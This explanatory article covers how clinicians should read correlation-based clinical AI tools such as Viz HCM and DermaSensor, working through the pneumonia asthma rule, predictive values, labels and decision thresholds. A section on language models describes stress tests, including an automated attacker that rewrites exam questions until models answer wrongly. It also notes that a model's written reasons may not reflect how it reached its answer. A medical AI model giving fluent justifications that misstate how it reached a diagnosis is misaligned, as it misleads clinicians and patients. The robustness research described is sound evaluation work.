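# Instructions and Onboarding for Clinicians Who Use Correlation-Based AI Tools

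## How correlation-based clinical tools work and what their users need to know

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) tools are programs that read patient data, such as an electrocardiogram, an image or a health record, and report that a disease may be present or that a patient is at risk. Many are *correlation-based*, meaning their output comes from statistical associations learned from past data, with no model of how the disease causes the findings. Typical examples authorised in the United States are Viz HCM, which examines electrocardiograms for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle), and DermaSensor, which assesses skin lesions.

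Clinicians learn about such a tool mainly from its instructions for use and from onboarding. The *instructions for use* are the part of a device's labelling in which the manufacturer describes its purpose, operation, performance and limits. *Onboarding* is the training and supervised practice a clinician gets on a particular tool, before first use and when the tool changes. What each should contain depends on where the tool's answers come from, and an old, unusually well-described case about pneumonia illustrates this.

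### From past cases to a flag

In the mid-1990s a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

Developers who build a tool from such data first choose a label, the answer the tool will have to predict. Here the label was whether the patient died, and 1,542 patients (10.86%) did. For a diagnostic tool, it might be a biopsy result or a specialist's reading. The developers also choose the inputs, in this case 46 features per patient, including age, history of asthma, respiration rate, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. They then divide the cases into one set for fitting the model and another for testing it. Caruana and colleagues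 fitted their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

In its simplest form, logistic regression, the model gives every feature a weight and adds the weighted features up:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_{46} x_{46}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability of death, the $x$ values are the patient's features and the $\beta$ values are the weights. Fitting means adjusting the weights until the estimated probabilities match the recorded deaths as closely as possible. A neural network works on the same principle but has far more weights and combines them in layers, so nobody can read a single feature's contribution from them. Fitting does not account for why a feature is associated with the outcome. If patients with some feature died less often than otherwise similar patients, its weight is negative, whatever the reason.

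The model produces a numerical score, and someone has to choose the *operating threshold*, the score at which the tool's output switches from negative to positive. A *positive output* is a flag, an alert or a score above that threshold. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, and *specificity* is the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag.

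An invented example shows what the threshold does. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, which makes its *prevalence* (the share of the patients tested who have the condition) 10%. At one threshold the tool flags 75 of the 100 ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, for a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%. The developers lower the threshold, and the tool now flags 90 of the ill and 180 of the healthy: 90% and 80%. The model is the same as before. Somebody has decided that 15 more cases found are worth 90 more false alarms, and a clinician who does not know about that decision will misread the flags. (How many flagged patients really have the disease, the positive predictive value, depends on prevalence too.)

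### The asthma rule

The pneumonia project also tried a system that learned explicit rules. It was less accurate than the neural networks, but people could read its rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

Physicians consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia patients, but a rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. According to a 2017 conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors on the project added that people with asthma probably watch their breathing more closely and so reach a hospital sooner.

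The score was meant to help decide who could safely go home. An asthmatic patient would get a low score, and a hospital that acted on it would withhold the care that had made the score low.

A clinician who knows why asthma is dangerous in pneumonia can ask what would happen to this patient without intensive care. The fitted weight can't be used to answer that question, because the data include hardly any patients with both conditions who went without intensive care. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the knowledge behind expert diagnosis as "illness scripts", which link predisposing factors, the disease process and its manifestations. A correlation-based tool captures the predisposing factors and the manifestations but not the disease process that connects them. Much expert diagnosis is also fast pattern recognition, as Sánchez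 stresses, but expertise lies in moving between quick recognition and deliberate checking, and clinicians can check a match against what they know of the disease process.

The project's researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients, even though the networks were more accurate. On one dataset the best network had an area under the curve of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (This figure is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor; 0.5 is guesswork.) The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem in ways such as removing the feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern,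 but a person could see the weight in that model and change it.

Caruana and colleagues then fitted a newer kind of readable model, which adds up one curve per feature and a few pairwise terms. It was slightly more accurate on this dataset than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843), and it found the asthma pattern again. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of death. The researchers suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive care. The model also rated patients as lower risk if they had no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, apparently because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well. The model had then partly learned the doctors' judgement, and that signal would vanish in a hospital that ordered the test for everyone. The missing result comes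 close to a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on the disease.

### Is reliance on correlation a defect?

Ethicists have argued about this for years, usually under the heading of "explainability". In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

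Blackman and Veerapen treat Alex John London's 2019 argument as the reference point for one side of the debate. London argues that medicine's knowledge of causes is patchy, so clinicians already make many decisions that rest on association and that nobody can fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium still lacks an explanation. Theory also has a poor record. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until trials showed otherwise. London concludes that careful testing deserves more weight than explanation, and that preferring a less accurate tool because people understand it puts patients at risk. On this view, the asthma rule correctly predicted who would die under usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs that care.

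In *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023), Chan calls the comparison with lithium the best objection to the view that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, but rejects it. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows which factors went into the decision. If the patient belongs to an age group that was barely represented in the trials, the doctor can decide not to prescribe it. Grote adds that trial results generalize less well for models than for drugs, because a model that works in one hospital can fail in another in the same city. One model for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but it could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

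Another difference is that a drug does not change. Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, points out that some AI systems keep changing their own algorithm after approval, and that even a "locked" system, whose algorithm stays fixed, may draw on new kinds of data. This is a good argument against adaptive systems but a much weaker one against a locked tool that reads one standard input, such as an electrocardiogram. Stier also objects that success in a population of patients does not establish success in a particular patient, but the same is true of every drug trial.

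Blackman and Veerapen mostly agree with London, provided that a clinician makes the final decision. A doctor can compare their patient with the people in a tool's training data, just as Chan's doctor does with a lithium trial. This requires developers to be open about how they built and tested the tool. An explanation of each output would not guarantee as much, since a wrong answer can come with a sensible-looking explanation.

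That reply covers age, ethnicity and whatever else the developers thought to report, but not the asthma case. A table of the training population would have shown asthmatic patients among the cases, and a doctor who checked it would have felt reassured. The doctor would still have needed to know that the label recorded deaths *after treatment*, and that treatment differed between groups. The critics are right that users need some way to foresee failure, but the pneumonia example suggests that a plain statement of what the label measured can largely meet that need without any theory of the disease.

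The two positions differ on what instructions for use should contain. On London's view, they should state exactly which decision the tool has been validated for, the patients and settings involved, and its accuracy compared with the alternatives, and they should warn against other uses. On the critics' view, they should also explain where the association is likely to fail, including which equipment and image quality the tool assumes, where the label came from, what care the patients had received, and whether the software has changed since testing. A manufacturer can supply all of this, and there is little reason to settle for the shorter list. The main disagreement is over a tool that is accurate in trials but whose failures nobody can anticipate. London would use it within its tested limits, while Chan generally would not.

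### Language models, which write out their reasons

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, learn statistical patterns from enormous quantities of text, but when asked about a patient they can give a diagnosis and a chain of medical reasons for it. Clinicians need to know whether the diagnosis depends on those reasons. Researchers have studied this by altering familiar exam questions and checking whether the models' scores change.

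Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. A model that works out the answer should still do well, since the medicine is the same. The team ran six models in March and April 2025, and all six scored lower on the altered questions. Among the "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.65% to 83.82% and o3-mini from 95.59% to 79.41%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 80.88% to 42.65%. Sixty-eight questions is a small sample, and the altered task is also harder because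 choosing "none" means ruling out every other option. Newer models have since overtaken all six.

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), a much larger follow-up, tested models from that year, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen 3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in late September. The best model scored 94.7% on MedQA when given answer options, above the 87% expert baseline. Across 2,576 questions from three exam sets, twelve models averaged 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them. The two versions of MedGemma, the only models in the group with specialised medical training, had the largest drops, at 40.0 and 37.6 points.

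The drop alone does not prove answer-spotting, though it looks like strong evidence, because people also find it easier to recognise an answer than to produce one. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore also tested for memorisation, by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models could do this for about a quarter of the questions. But for every model, the largest group of questions, between 55.9% and 71.0% of the total, was those it answered correctly and could *not* reconstruct. Familiarity helps, by 7.4 points with the options and 14.5 without, but it does not account for most of the score.

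The most alarming result comes from *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026), which tested sixteen models, including o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, on questions that each model had first answered correctly. An automated attacker altered each question, for example by adding a distracting story or a physiologically impossible value, then read the reply and tried another change, for up to five rounds. Of the answers that had been correct, 94% became wrong; for o4-mini, the most robust model, 69% did. These figures measure the worst case, because a question counts as failed if any alteration in the sequence works. They are a poor guide to how often a model errs in ordinary use and shouldn't be compared with the figures from Bedi and colleagues.

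*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) provides evidence against superficial pattern matching, but goes too far in concluding that its results rule it out. The study scored ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on both their diagnoses and the reasoning they gave. Over 3,033 combinations of case and model, the two scores never differed by three points or more, and knowing one removed about 41% of the uncertainty about the other. But the models wrote their reasoning to justify the diagnosis, so a model that had reached the right diagnosis by association could still have written a good textbook justification for it.

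The division between reasoning and pattern matching may be the wrong one. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and language models both handle everyday causal problems by matching patterns, because this suits such problems better than abstract models do. Its evidence does not cover diagnosis. Whether a model reasons or matches patterns, the fluent reasons it gives are part of its output, and clinicians need to check them like the rest. These reasons do not show how the model arrived at its answer, and instructions for a tool built on a language model should state this plainly.

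### What the user has to be able to answer

An accurate tool does not help patients if its users ignore it. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted the dispatcher, without giving reasons, when it classified a call as a cardiac arrest. The model was faster and more sensitive than the dispatchers. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers working alone, and they apparently tended to disregard the alerts. Nobody has studied why, but Hildt considers poor training, lack of trust and the tool's many false alarms plausible reasons.

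*Trust* is a user's attitude towards a tool, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. *Reliance* is what the user does with the output, and it is appropriate when the user follows the tool where it is right and overrides it where it is wrong. The Copenhagen dispatchers apparently relied on their tool too little. The opposite failure is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what it does not flag. Sánchez suggests that users form a hypothesis before looking at the output, treat the output as one piece of evidence, and look into any disagreement. This habit should guard against both failures, though Sánchez does not present it as a tested method.

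To work that way, clinicians need concrete answers to three questions about the particular tool, as the pneumonia score illustrates.

- **What does a positive output mean?** A score above the threshold marks a patient as likely to die *despite* the care that similar patients usually received. A score below it therefore does not show that the patient would survive without that care.
- **What should happen next?** For the pneumonia score, a clinician would have to assess the patient before anyone went home on the strength of a low number. For a diagnostic tool the next step is often a *confirmatory test*, a further test that establishes or excludes the condition after a positive output.
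- **When is there reason to doubt the tool?** Here the answer is whenever the patient belongs to a group that hospitals treat unusually early or aggressively, as they did people with asthma.

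## What a positive output means

A clinician who receives a flag wants to know how likely the patient is to have the disease. The *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the disease, estimates this likelihood. Sensitivity and specificity don't, because they measure how often the tool is right among patients already known to have the disease or not to have it. For a rare disease, prevalence can affect PPV more than sensitivity or specificity does.

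### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis once some evidence has come in. For a positive output it reads:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

The probability that a flagged patient has the disease is the share of all patients who have the disease and get a flag, divided by the share of all patients who get a flag. If the disease is rare, nearly everyone tested is free of it, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more false flags than true ones.

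A second form of the rule is easier to use with a patient in the room. It works with odds, meaning the probability divided by one minus the probability (20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25):

$$\text{odds after the output} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The *likelihood ratio* is the factor by which an output multiplies the odds that the patient has the condition. For a positive output it equals sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and for a negative output (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A doctor can estimate the starting odds from the prevalence among similar patients, but should start higher if they know that the patient's brother has the condition.

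### Viz HCM: strong evidence for a rare disease

The US Food and Drug Administration's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* describes the tool's main accuracy test. Researchers ran Viz HCM on 3,196 electrocardiograms from three Massachusetts hospitals, after a cardiologist had reviewed the patients' charts and any imaging to determine who had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM). The tool flagged 199 of the 291 patients with HCM and 25 of the 2,905 controls, for a sensitivity of 68.4% and a specificity of 99.1%.

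So 199 of the 224 flags were right, or 89%. No clinic that tests ordinary patients should expect that figure, because the researchers had assembled a test set in which 9% of the patients had HCM. The FDA's own PPV assumes a prevalence of 0.2%, or 1 person in 500, and comes to 13.7% (95% confidence interval 10.1% to 19.9%). Among 100,000 such patients:

- 200 have HCM. The tool flags about 137 of them and misses 63.
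- 99,800 do not have HCM. The tool flags about 859 of them anyway.

Six flags in seven are therefore false, but a flag is still strong evidence. Its likelihood ratio is about 79, which raises the patient's probability of having the condition from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 7. Clinicians need to hear both facts, because they may start to ignore flags if they know only that most are false, and will treat a flag as almost a diagnosis if all they know is that the tool is 99% specific.

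The PPV depends heavily on the assumed prevalence. *Artificial Intelligence for the Detection of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy From Standard Electrocardiogram* (Park, Kermanshahchi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates for adults from 0.2% to 1.4%. At 1.4%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 53%.

The choice of patients can push the PPV higher still. Park and colleagues tested Viz HCM at a Los Angeles hospital on 150 patients with HCM and 83 controls whose scans showed no disease of the heart muscle. The tool flagged 87 of the patients and none of the controls, a PPV of 100%. But with so few controls, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 4.4%, and at that rate the PPV in a population with a prevalence of 0.2% would be below 3%. *Advanced Diagnosis of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy with AI-ECG* (2025) reports a PPV and a specificity of 95% for the same company's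 algorithm. At 0.2% prevalence, a tool with that specificity would have a PPV under 4% even if it caught every case, so a PPV reported without the prevalence is close to useless.

Figures from routine use are more helpful. In Cleveland Clinic's *AI-Enhanced ECG Analysis Shows Strong Accuracy in Detecting Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*, the algorithm read the first ECG of 45,873 consecutive adults and flagged 1,265, of whom 574 (45%) had HCM. But doctors had already diagnosed 511 of those 574, so their flags added no new information. Of the 754 flagged patients without an earlier diagnosis, 63 (8%) turned out to have HCM, and this is the relevant figure when a flag is unexpected. It is lower than the FDA's 13.7%, even though at least 1.25% of patients at this referral centre had HCM, because it depends on the prevalence of undiagnosed disease, which was only about 0.14% going by the cases found.

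### DermaSensor: weak evidence for a common problem

DermaSensor shines light into a skin lesion and analyses what scatters back. It is meant for doctors who are not dermatologists to use on lesions they already find suspicious. It displays either "Monitor" (negative) or "Investigate Further" (positive). The FDA's summary for the device, reprinted by the medical-software consultancy Innolitics, describes a study of 1,579 biopsied lesions. Pathologists classed 224 of them as high-risk, meaning melanoma, either of two other common skin cancers, or a severely atypical mole. The device gave a positive output for 214 of the 224 high-risk lesions (a sensitivity of 95.5%) and a negative output for 281 of the 1,355 low-risk lesions (a specificity of 20.7%).

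By those counts, 1,074 of the 1,288 positive outputs were false positives, so 16.6% were correct. Of all the lesions, 14.2% were high-risk, so a positive output multiplies the odds that a lesion is high-risk by only 1.2.

| | Viz HCM, at 0.2% prevalence | DermaSensor, in its main study |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the output | 0.2% | 14.2% |
| Likelihood ratio, positive output | 79 | 1.2 |
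| Probability after a positive output | 13.7% | 16.6% |
| Likelihood ratio, negative output | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Probability after a negative output | 0.06% | 3.4% |

The two PPVs are similar, but a Viz HCM flag raises the probability of disease almost seventyfold, while a DermaSensor positive barely changes it. A doctor already inclined to refer a lesion learns very little from "Investigate Further". DermaSensor is mostly useful for its negative output, which only 291 of the 1,579 lesions received.

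These likelihood ratios also depend on which lesions are tested. Tepedino, Baltazar and colleagues (2024), in *Elastic Scattering Spectroscopy on Patient-Selected Lesions Concerning for Skin Cancer*, tried DermaSensor on lesions that patients, not doctors, had found worrying. Specificity was 60.7%, about three times as high as in the main study, presumably because many of these lesions were plainly harmless. A positive output multiplied the odds of cancer by 2.3, raising the probability from 6.5% to 13.6%. These figures are uncertain because the study had only ten cancers, relied in most cases on a panel judging photographs instead of biopsy, and was paid for by the manufacturer. Still, they are a reason not to apply a likelihood ratio from one group of patients to a very different one.

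### Why a score is not a probability

The Viz HCM flag is based on a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.85 does not mean an 85% chance of HCM, although Park and colleagues describe 1 as a "100% probability of HCM". All 1,265 flagged patients in the Cleveland data scored 0.85 or more, so if the score were a probability, at least 85% of them should have had HCM. Only 45% did, including the cases doctors already knew about.

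*Calibration* is agreement between the probabilities a tool gives and the rates later observed. A poorly calibrated tool can still sort patients well, because sensitivity and specificity depend only on which patients score above the threshold. For example, squaring every score and the threshold would change the apparent probabilities but leave sensitivity and specificity the same.

Researchers can repair calibration after the fact. According to Mount Sinai's *Calibration of AI Algorithm Scores Can Help Identify High-Risk Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy Patients*, a team there ran Viz HCM on nearly 71,000 patients, had cardiologists review the records of the 1,522 whom it flagged, and fitted a logistic regression that turns a score into a probability. In the simplest version of that method, with $s$ for the score,

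$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,s$$

and the reviewed cases determine $a$ and $b$. The clinician can then tell a patient that the chance of HCM is about 60% instead of "high risk". Viz.ai, the maker of the tool, sponsored the study.

The result is local, as the team stressed. If only the prevalence changes, every patient's odds of HCM change by the same factor, so $a$ is wrong for the new place. Suppose a score corresponds to a 60% chance of HCM in a hospital where 1.25% of patients have it. In a population with a prevalence of 0.2%, the same score would correspond to a chance of about 19%.

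DermaSensor's score is a different sort of number. It appears only with a positive output, runs from 1 to 10, and expresses how closely the lesion's spectrum resembles those of malignant lesions. The FDA's summary gives the number of high-risk lesions at each score, here grouped:

| Output | Lesions | High-risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 291 | 10 | 3.4% |
| Score 1 to 3 | 592 | 35 | 5.9% |
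| Score 4 to 5 | 235 | 26 | 11.1% |
| Score 6 to 8 | 322 | 84 | 26.1% |
| Score 9 | 77 | 31 | 40.3% |
| Score 10 | 62 | 38 | 61.3% |

DermaSensor's *Skin Cancer Detection, Simplified*, a page for prospective users, accurately gives the rate of skin cancer as 6% for a score of 1 and 61% for a score of 10. It omits that the lowest rate was 3.3%, for a score of 2, which is no higher than the rate for "Monitor". At every score from 1 to 5, the rate was below the 14.2% for all lesions in the study, and nearly two-thirds of the positive outputs fell in that range. For those patients, "Investigate Further" and the score together were mildly reassuring evidence.

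Even so, DermaSensor's *Device Label* tells users to treat a low score as a positive output, and the counts support this. If doctors dismissed scores of 1 to 3, sensitivity would fall from 95.5% to 80%, below the 83% that the study's primary care doctors achieved without the device. A lesion with a 6% chance of being cancer may well be worth showing to a specialist, even though the chance was higher before the scan.

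The difference between a 3 and a 5 also means little. When investigators scanned the same lesions twice, a score between 1 and 8 was repeated less than 37.5% of the time, and a 10 was repeated 62.5% of the time. The FDA also warned that the rates at each score would change with the prevalence of skin cancer, and were meant to show a trend, not to predict the PPV in a clinic.

### The threshold, and what a negative output leaves open

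The two manufacturers set their thresholds with opposite priorities. Viz HCM's was 0.84 in the study by Park and colleagues, chosen to limit false alarms in a population where few people have the disease. DermaSensor's allows many false alarms because missing a melanoma is much worse than making an unnecessary referral. Despite the 1.2, DermaSensor sorted lesions at least as well as the primary care doctors did. Its area under the curve was 0.79 against their 0.74, and at the device's sensitivity the doctors' specificity would have been only 9.0%.

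In Cleveland Clinic's results for one tool, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 and then 0.95 increased specificity from 98.4% to 99.1% and then 99.6%, but reduced sensitivity from 100% to 80% and then 50%. The 100% is an artefact of the design, because the lowest threshold defined who counted as a newly found case. At these sensitivities and specificities, the PPV would rise from 45% to about 53% and then about 60%.

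A high threshold has a price on the negative side. Viz HCM missed 92 of 291 cases, nearly a third, and its negative output multiplies the odds by 0.32. For a patient at 1 in 500, this hardly matters, since the chance drops to about 1 in 1,600. But take a patient whose symptoms and family history put the chance at 20%. A negative output brings it down only to about 7%, which is still far too high to drop the question. The FDA therefore states that the results "are not intended to rule-out HCM follow-up". (Its benefit-risk discussion then muddles the point by saying that specificity is high enough to address the risk of false negatives. Specificity has no bearing on false negatives; sensitivity does.)

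DermaSensor correctly advertises that 97% of lesions with a "Monitor" result were benign, but about 86% were low-risk before anyone scanned them. A bigger worry is that a second scan confirmed a negative output only 46% of the time. It confirmed a positive output 95% of the time, as one would expect from a device that gives a positive output for four in five lesions.

### Counting the same evidence twice

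Suppose a cardiologist looks at the ECG after a flag and sees signs of a thickened left ventricle, one of the most common abnormalities in HCM. The algorithm used the same tracing, and those signs are probably part of why it raised the flag, so treating them as a second piece of evidence for the disease would probably count them twice.

In odds form, the correct calculation for two pieces of evidence is:

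$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times LR_{\text{flag}} \times LR_{\text{finding, given the flag}}$$

The last factor compares patients with and without HCM *among those already flagged*. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the ECG signs are five times as common in people with HCM as in everyone else. A clinician who starts at 0.2% and multiplies the odds by 79 for the flag and then by 5 for the signs gets 44%. If the signs add no information beyond the flag, the last factor is 1 and the answer is still 13.7%. The true probability is likely near the lower figure, because the falsely flagged patients at Cleveland Clinic included people with high blood pressure and aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve). These conditions also thicken the heart muscle, so signs of thickening do little to separate HCM from other causes among flagged patients.

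A family history of HCM, by contrast, should count in full, or nearly so, because the algorithm has no access to it. Users therefore need a list of a tool's inputs. The pneumonia model described earlier used age, so a doctor who raised its score because the patient was old would have counted age twice.

Clinicians can also double count when they choose the starting probability. The 14.2% for DermaSensor is the rate among lesions that a doctor had already judged suspicious. A clinician who starts at 14% and raises it because the lesion looks suspicious, before applying the output, counts that suspicion twice. A higher starting point is justified only if something makes this lesion stand out from other suspicious lesions.

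### The flag predicts the label

The label behind Viz HCM came at least partly from diagnosis codes. Its developers counted a patient as negative if the record held no ICD code for HCM. Using codes avoids having to review 300,000 charts by hand, but Park and colleagues cite evidence that up to a third of HCM codes are wrong, often because the patient's heart muscle has thickened for another reason. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* (2026), a review, finds that competing HCM algorithms also differ in their labels. Some labels come from imaging or expert review and others partly from codes, so the meaning of "HCM-positive" varies somewhat between studies.

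Missing codes are a problem too. Cleveland Clinic repeats an estimate that doctors have overlooked or misdiagnosed nearly 85% of HCM cases. If that is right and 0.2% of people have the disease, about five of the 2,905 controls in the FDA test could have had undiagnosed HCM, and perhaps three of the 25 positives counted as false were correct. More generally, a model trained on diagnosed patients learns what HCM looks like in cases doctors have found. Its performance on such cases doesn't establish how well it detects the ones doctors tend to miss.

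The test set had better labels than the training data, since a cardiologist went through the charts. But the FDA's summary says that the cardiologist confirmed HCM with the Cornell or the Sokolow-Lyon criteria, and both of these are rules for detecting a thickened ventricle from the voltages on an ECG. To the extent that those rules decided who counted as a case, the reference diagnosis depended on the same kind of recording that the tool was reading, which would flatter its accuracy. Against magnetic resonance imaging, a much more independent standard, Park and colleagues found a sensitivity of 58%, ten points lower. (The patients also differed, so the label may not explain the whole gap.)

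### How well clinicians estimate predictive value

Clinicians may not work out the PPV correctly if the instructions give only sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. In 1978, Casscells and colleagues found that most of the physicians, junior hospital doctors and students they questioned overestimated the PPV of a laboratory test. Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues (2014), in *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, put a similar question to 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students. They asked how likely someone with a positive result is to have a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, if the test has a false positive rate of 5%. If the test misses nobody, 1,000 people will produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. Fourteen people answered correctly, while 27 said 95%.

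The usual explanation for the 95% is that people swap the two conditional probabilities, mistaking the test's accuracy for the chance of disease. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* (2023) describes this confusion between PPV and sensitivity as common among clinicians.

In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) used more realistic cases. They asked 553 primary care practitioners in the United States, about half of them residents, for estimates before and after a test. For a 45-year-old woman with no particular risk factors, the median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 5% before a mammogram and 50% after a positive one. The evidence supports 0.2% to 0.3% before and 3% to 9% after. For a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain, the estimates rose from 10% to 70% after a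 positive stress test, while the evidence supports at most 4.4% before and 11% after. On the abstract question about a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the median answer was again 95%.

Because they had both estimates, Morgan and colleagues could calculate the likelihood ratio that each person had implicitly used. For the stress test, the median was 21, when the true figure is between 2 and 3. For a urine culture, the median was 9, which is correct, but the practitioners still arrived at a probability of 80% when the evidence supports no more than 8.3%. They had started from 20% for a patient whose real chance of a urinary infection was at most 1%. Overestimates of the starting probability accounted for most of the error across the survey. Instructions that taught clinicians only about a tool's accuracy would not correct this mistake. Doctors outside the United States also overestimate.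 *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024) reports interviews with 414 family physicians in Istanbul, whose estimates were too high in all six scenarios, before and after testing.

### Do natural frequencies help?

The breakdown of 100,000 patients above uses *natural frequencies*, whole-number counts that start from one group of people and therefore reflect the prevalence. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier study in which Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer tested the format on physicians. The physicians estimated the chance of colon cancer after a positive stool test, which was about 5%. Only one of the 24 who received the information as probabilities gave a correct or nearly correct answer, compared with 16 of the 24 who received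 it as natural frequencies. In the 2015 paper's own research, medical students faced harder problems, such as tests with three possible results, and natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers by an average of 37 percentage points. This is relevant to tools like DermaSensor, whose output has more than two levels.

Results among the general public are less impressive. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which only 24% of participants solved such problems with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with probabilities. In the paper's own study, many participants converted the natural frequencies back into probabilities and became confused.

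Training also seems to help. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, gave 577 final-year medical students one probability problem and one natural-frequency problem before and after an hour's lesson on turning probabilities into counts. The share who solved the probability problem rose from about a third to 64%, and the share who solved the natural-frequency problem rose from 68% to 89%. The effect of format is hard to isolate because the two problems covered different topics (poisonous mushrooms and members of a choir), and one may have been easier. The study also had no untrained comparison group, and students saw the same problems twice.

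A randomised trial gives more reason for caution about how to teach. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, assigned 231 South Korean medical students to a 15-minute video on either natural-frequency trees or the ordinary formula. The tree group answered 87% of questions correctly straight after the video and 72% a month later, compared with 86% and 68% for the formula group. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among students with no earlier teaching on the subject, the tree group did better after a month (75% against 59%), but the researchers added this analysis later. All the test questions gave their figures as probabilities, so the trial didn't test the benefit of receiving counts instead.

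Manufacturers and hospitals have a stronger case for printing the counts than for any particular lesson. The counts take up one line of text, spare the clinician the calculation, and already include the prevalence, so nobody can leave it out. Clinicians forget some of what a lesson taught them within a month, but they can still read the counts in the instructions.

### A sentence for the instructions

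A good statement about a positive output has to name the label, give the PPV in counts together with the prevalence behind it, and warn against double counting. The FDA's figures supply the numbers for Viz HCM, and a hospital with its own data on previously undiagnosed patients should substitute them. The choice of follow-up test needs its own instruction. The sentence could run:

> A flag means that this ECG resembles those of patients diagnosed with HCM. If 200 of every 100,000 patients tested have HCM, the tool will flag about 1,000 patients, about 140 with the disease and 860 without it. Abnormalities you can see on the same ECG add little to that estimate.

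## When a positive output needs a confirmatory test

By the FDA's figures, a patient whom Viz HCM flags has about a 14% chance of having HCM. That is too high to ignore and probably too low to treat. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the physicians Pauker and Kassirer gave doctors a way to make this judgement exact. A doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the *testing threshold*, and should treat without testing if it is above a higher *test-treatment threshold*. A test is worth doing only between the two, because outside that range its result can't change what the doctor does.

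### Deriving the thresholds

Suppose for a moment that no further test exists. Treatment brings a benefit $B$ to a patient who has the disease and does harm $H$ to a patient who does not, in each case compared with leaving that patient untreated. If $p$ is the probability of disease, treatment is worth giving when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

$$pB > (1-p)H \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

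*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same threshold as $1/(1+B/H)$. Expressed as odds, it is $H/B$, so a safe treatment for a dangerous disease has a low threshold.

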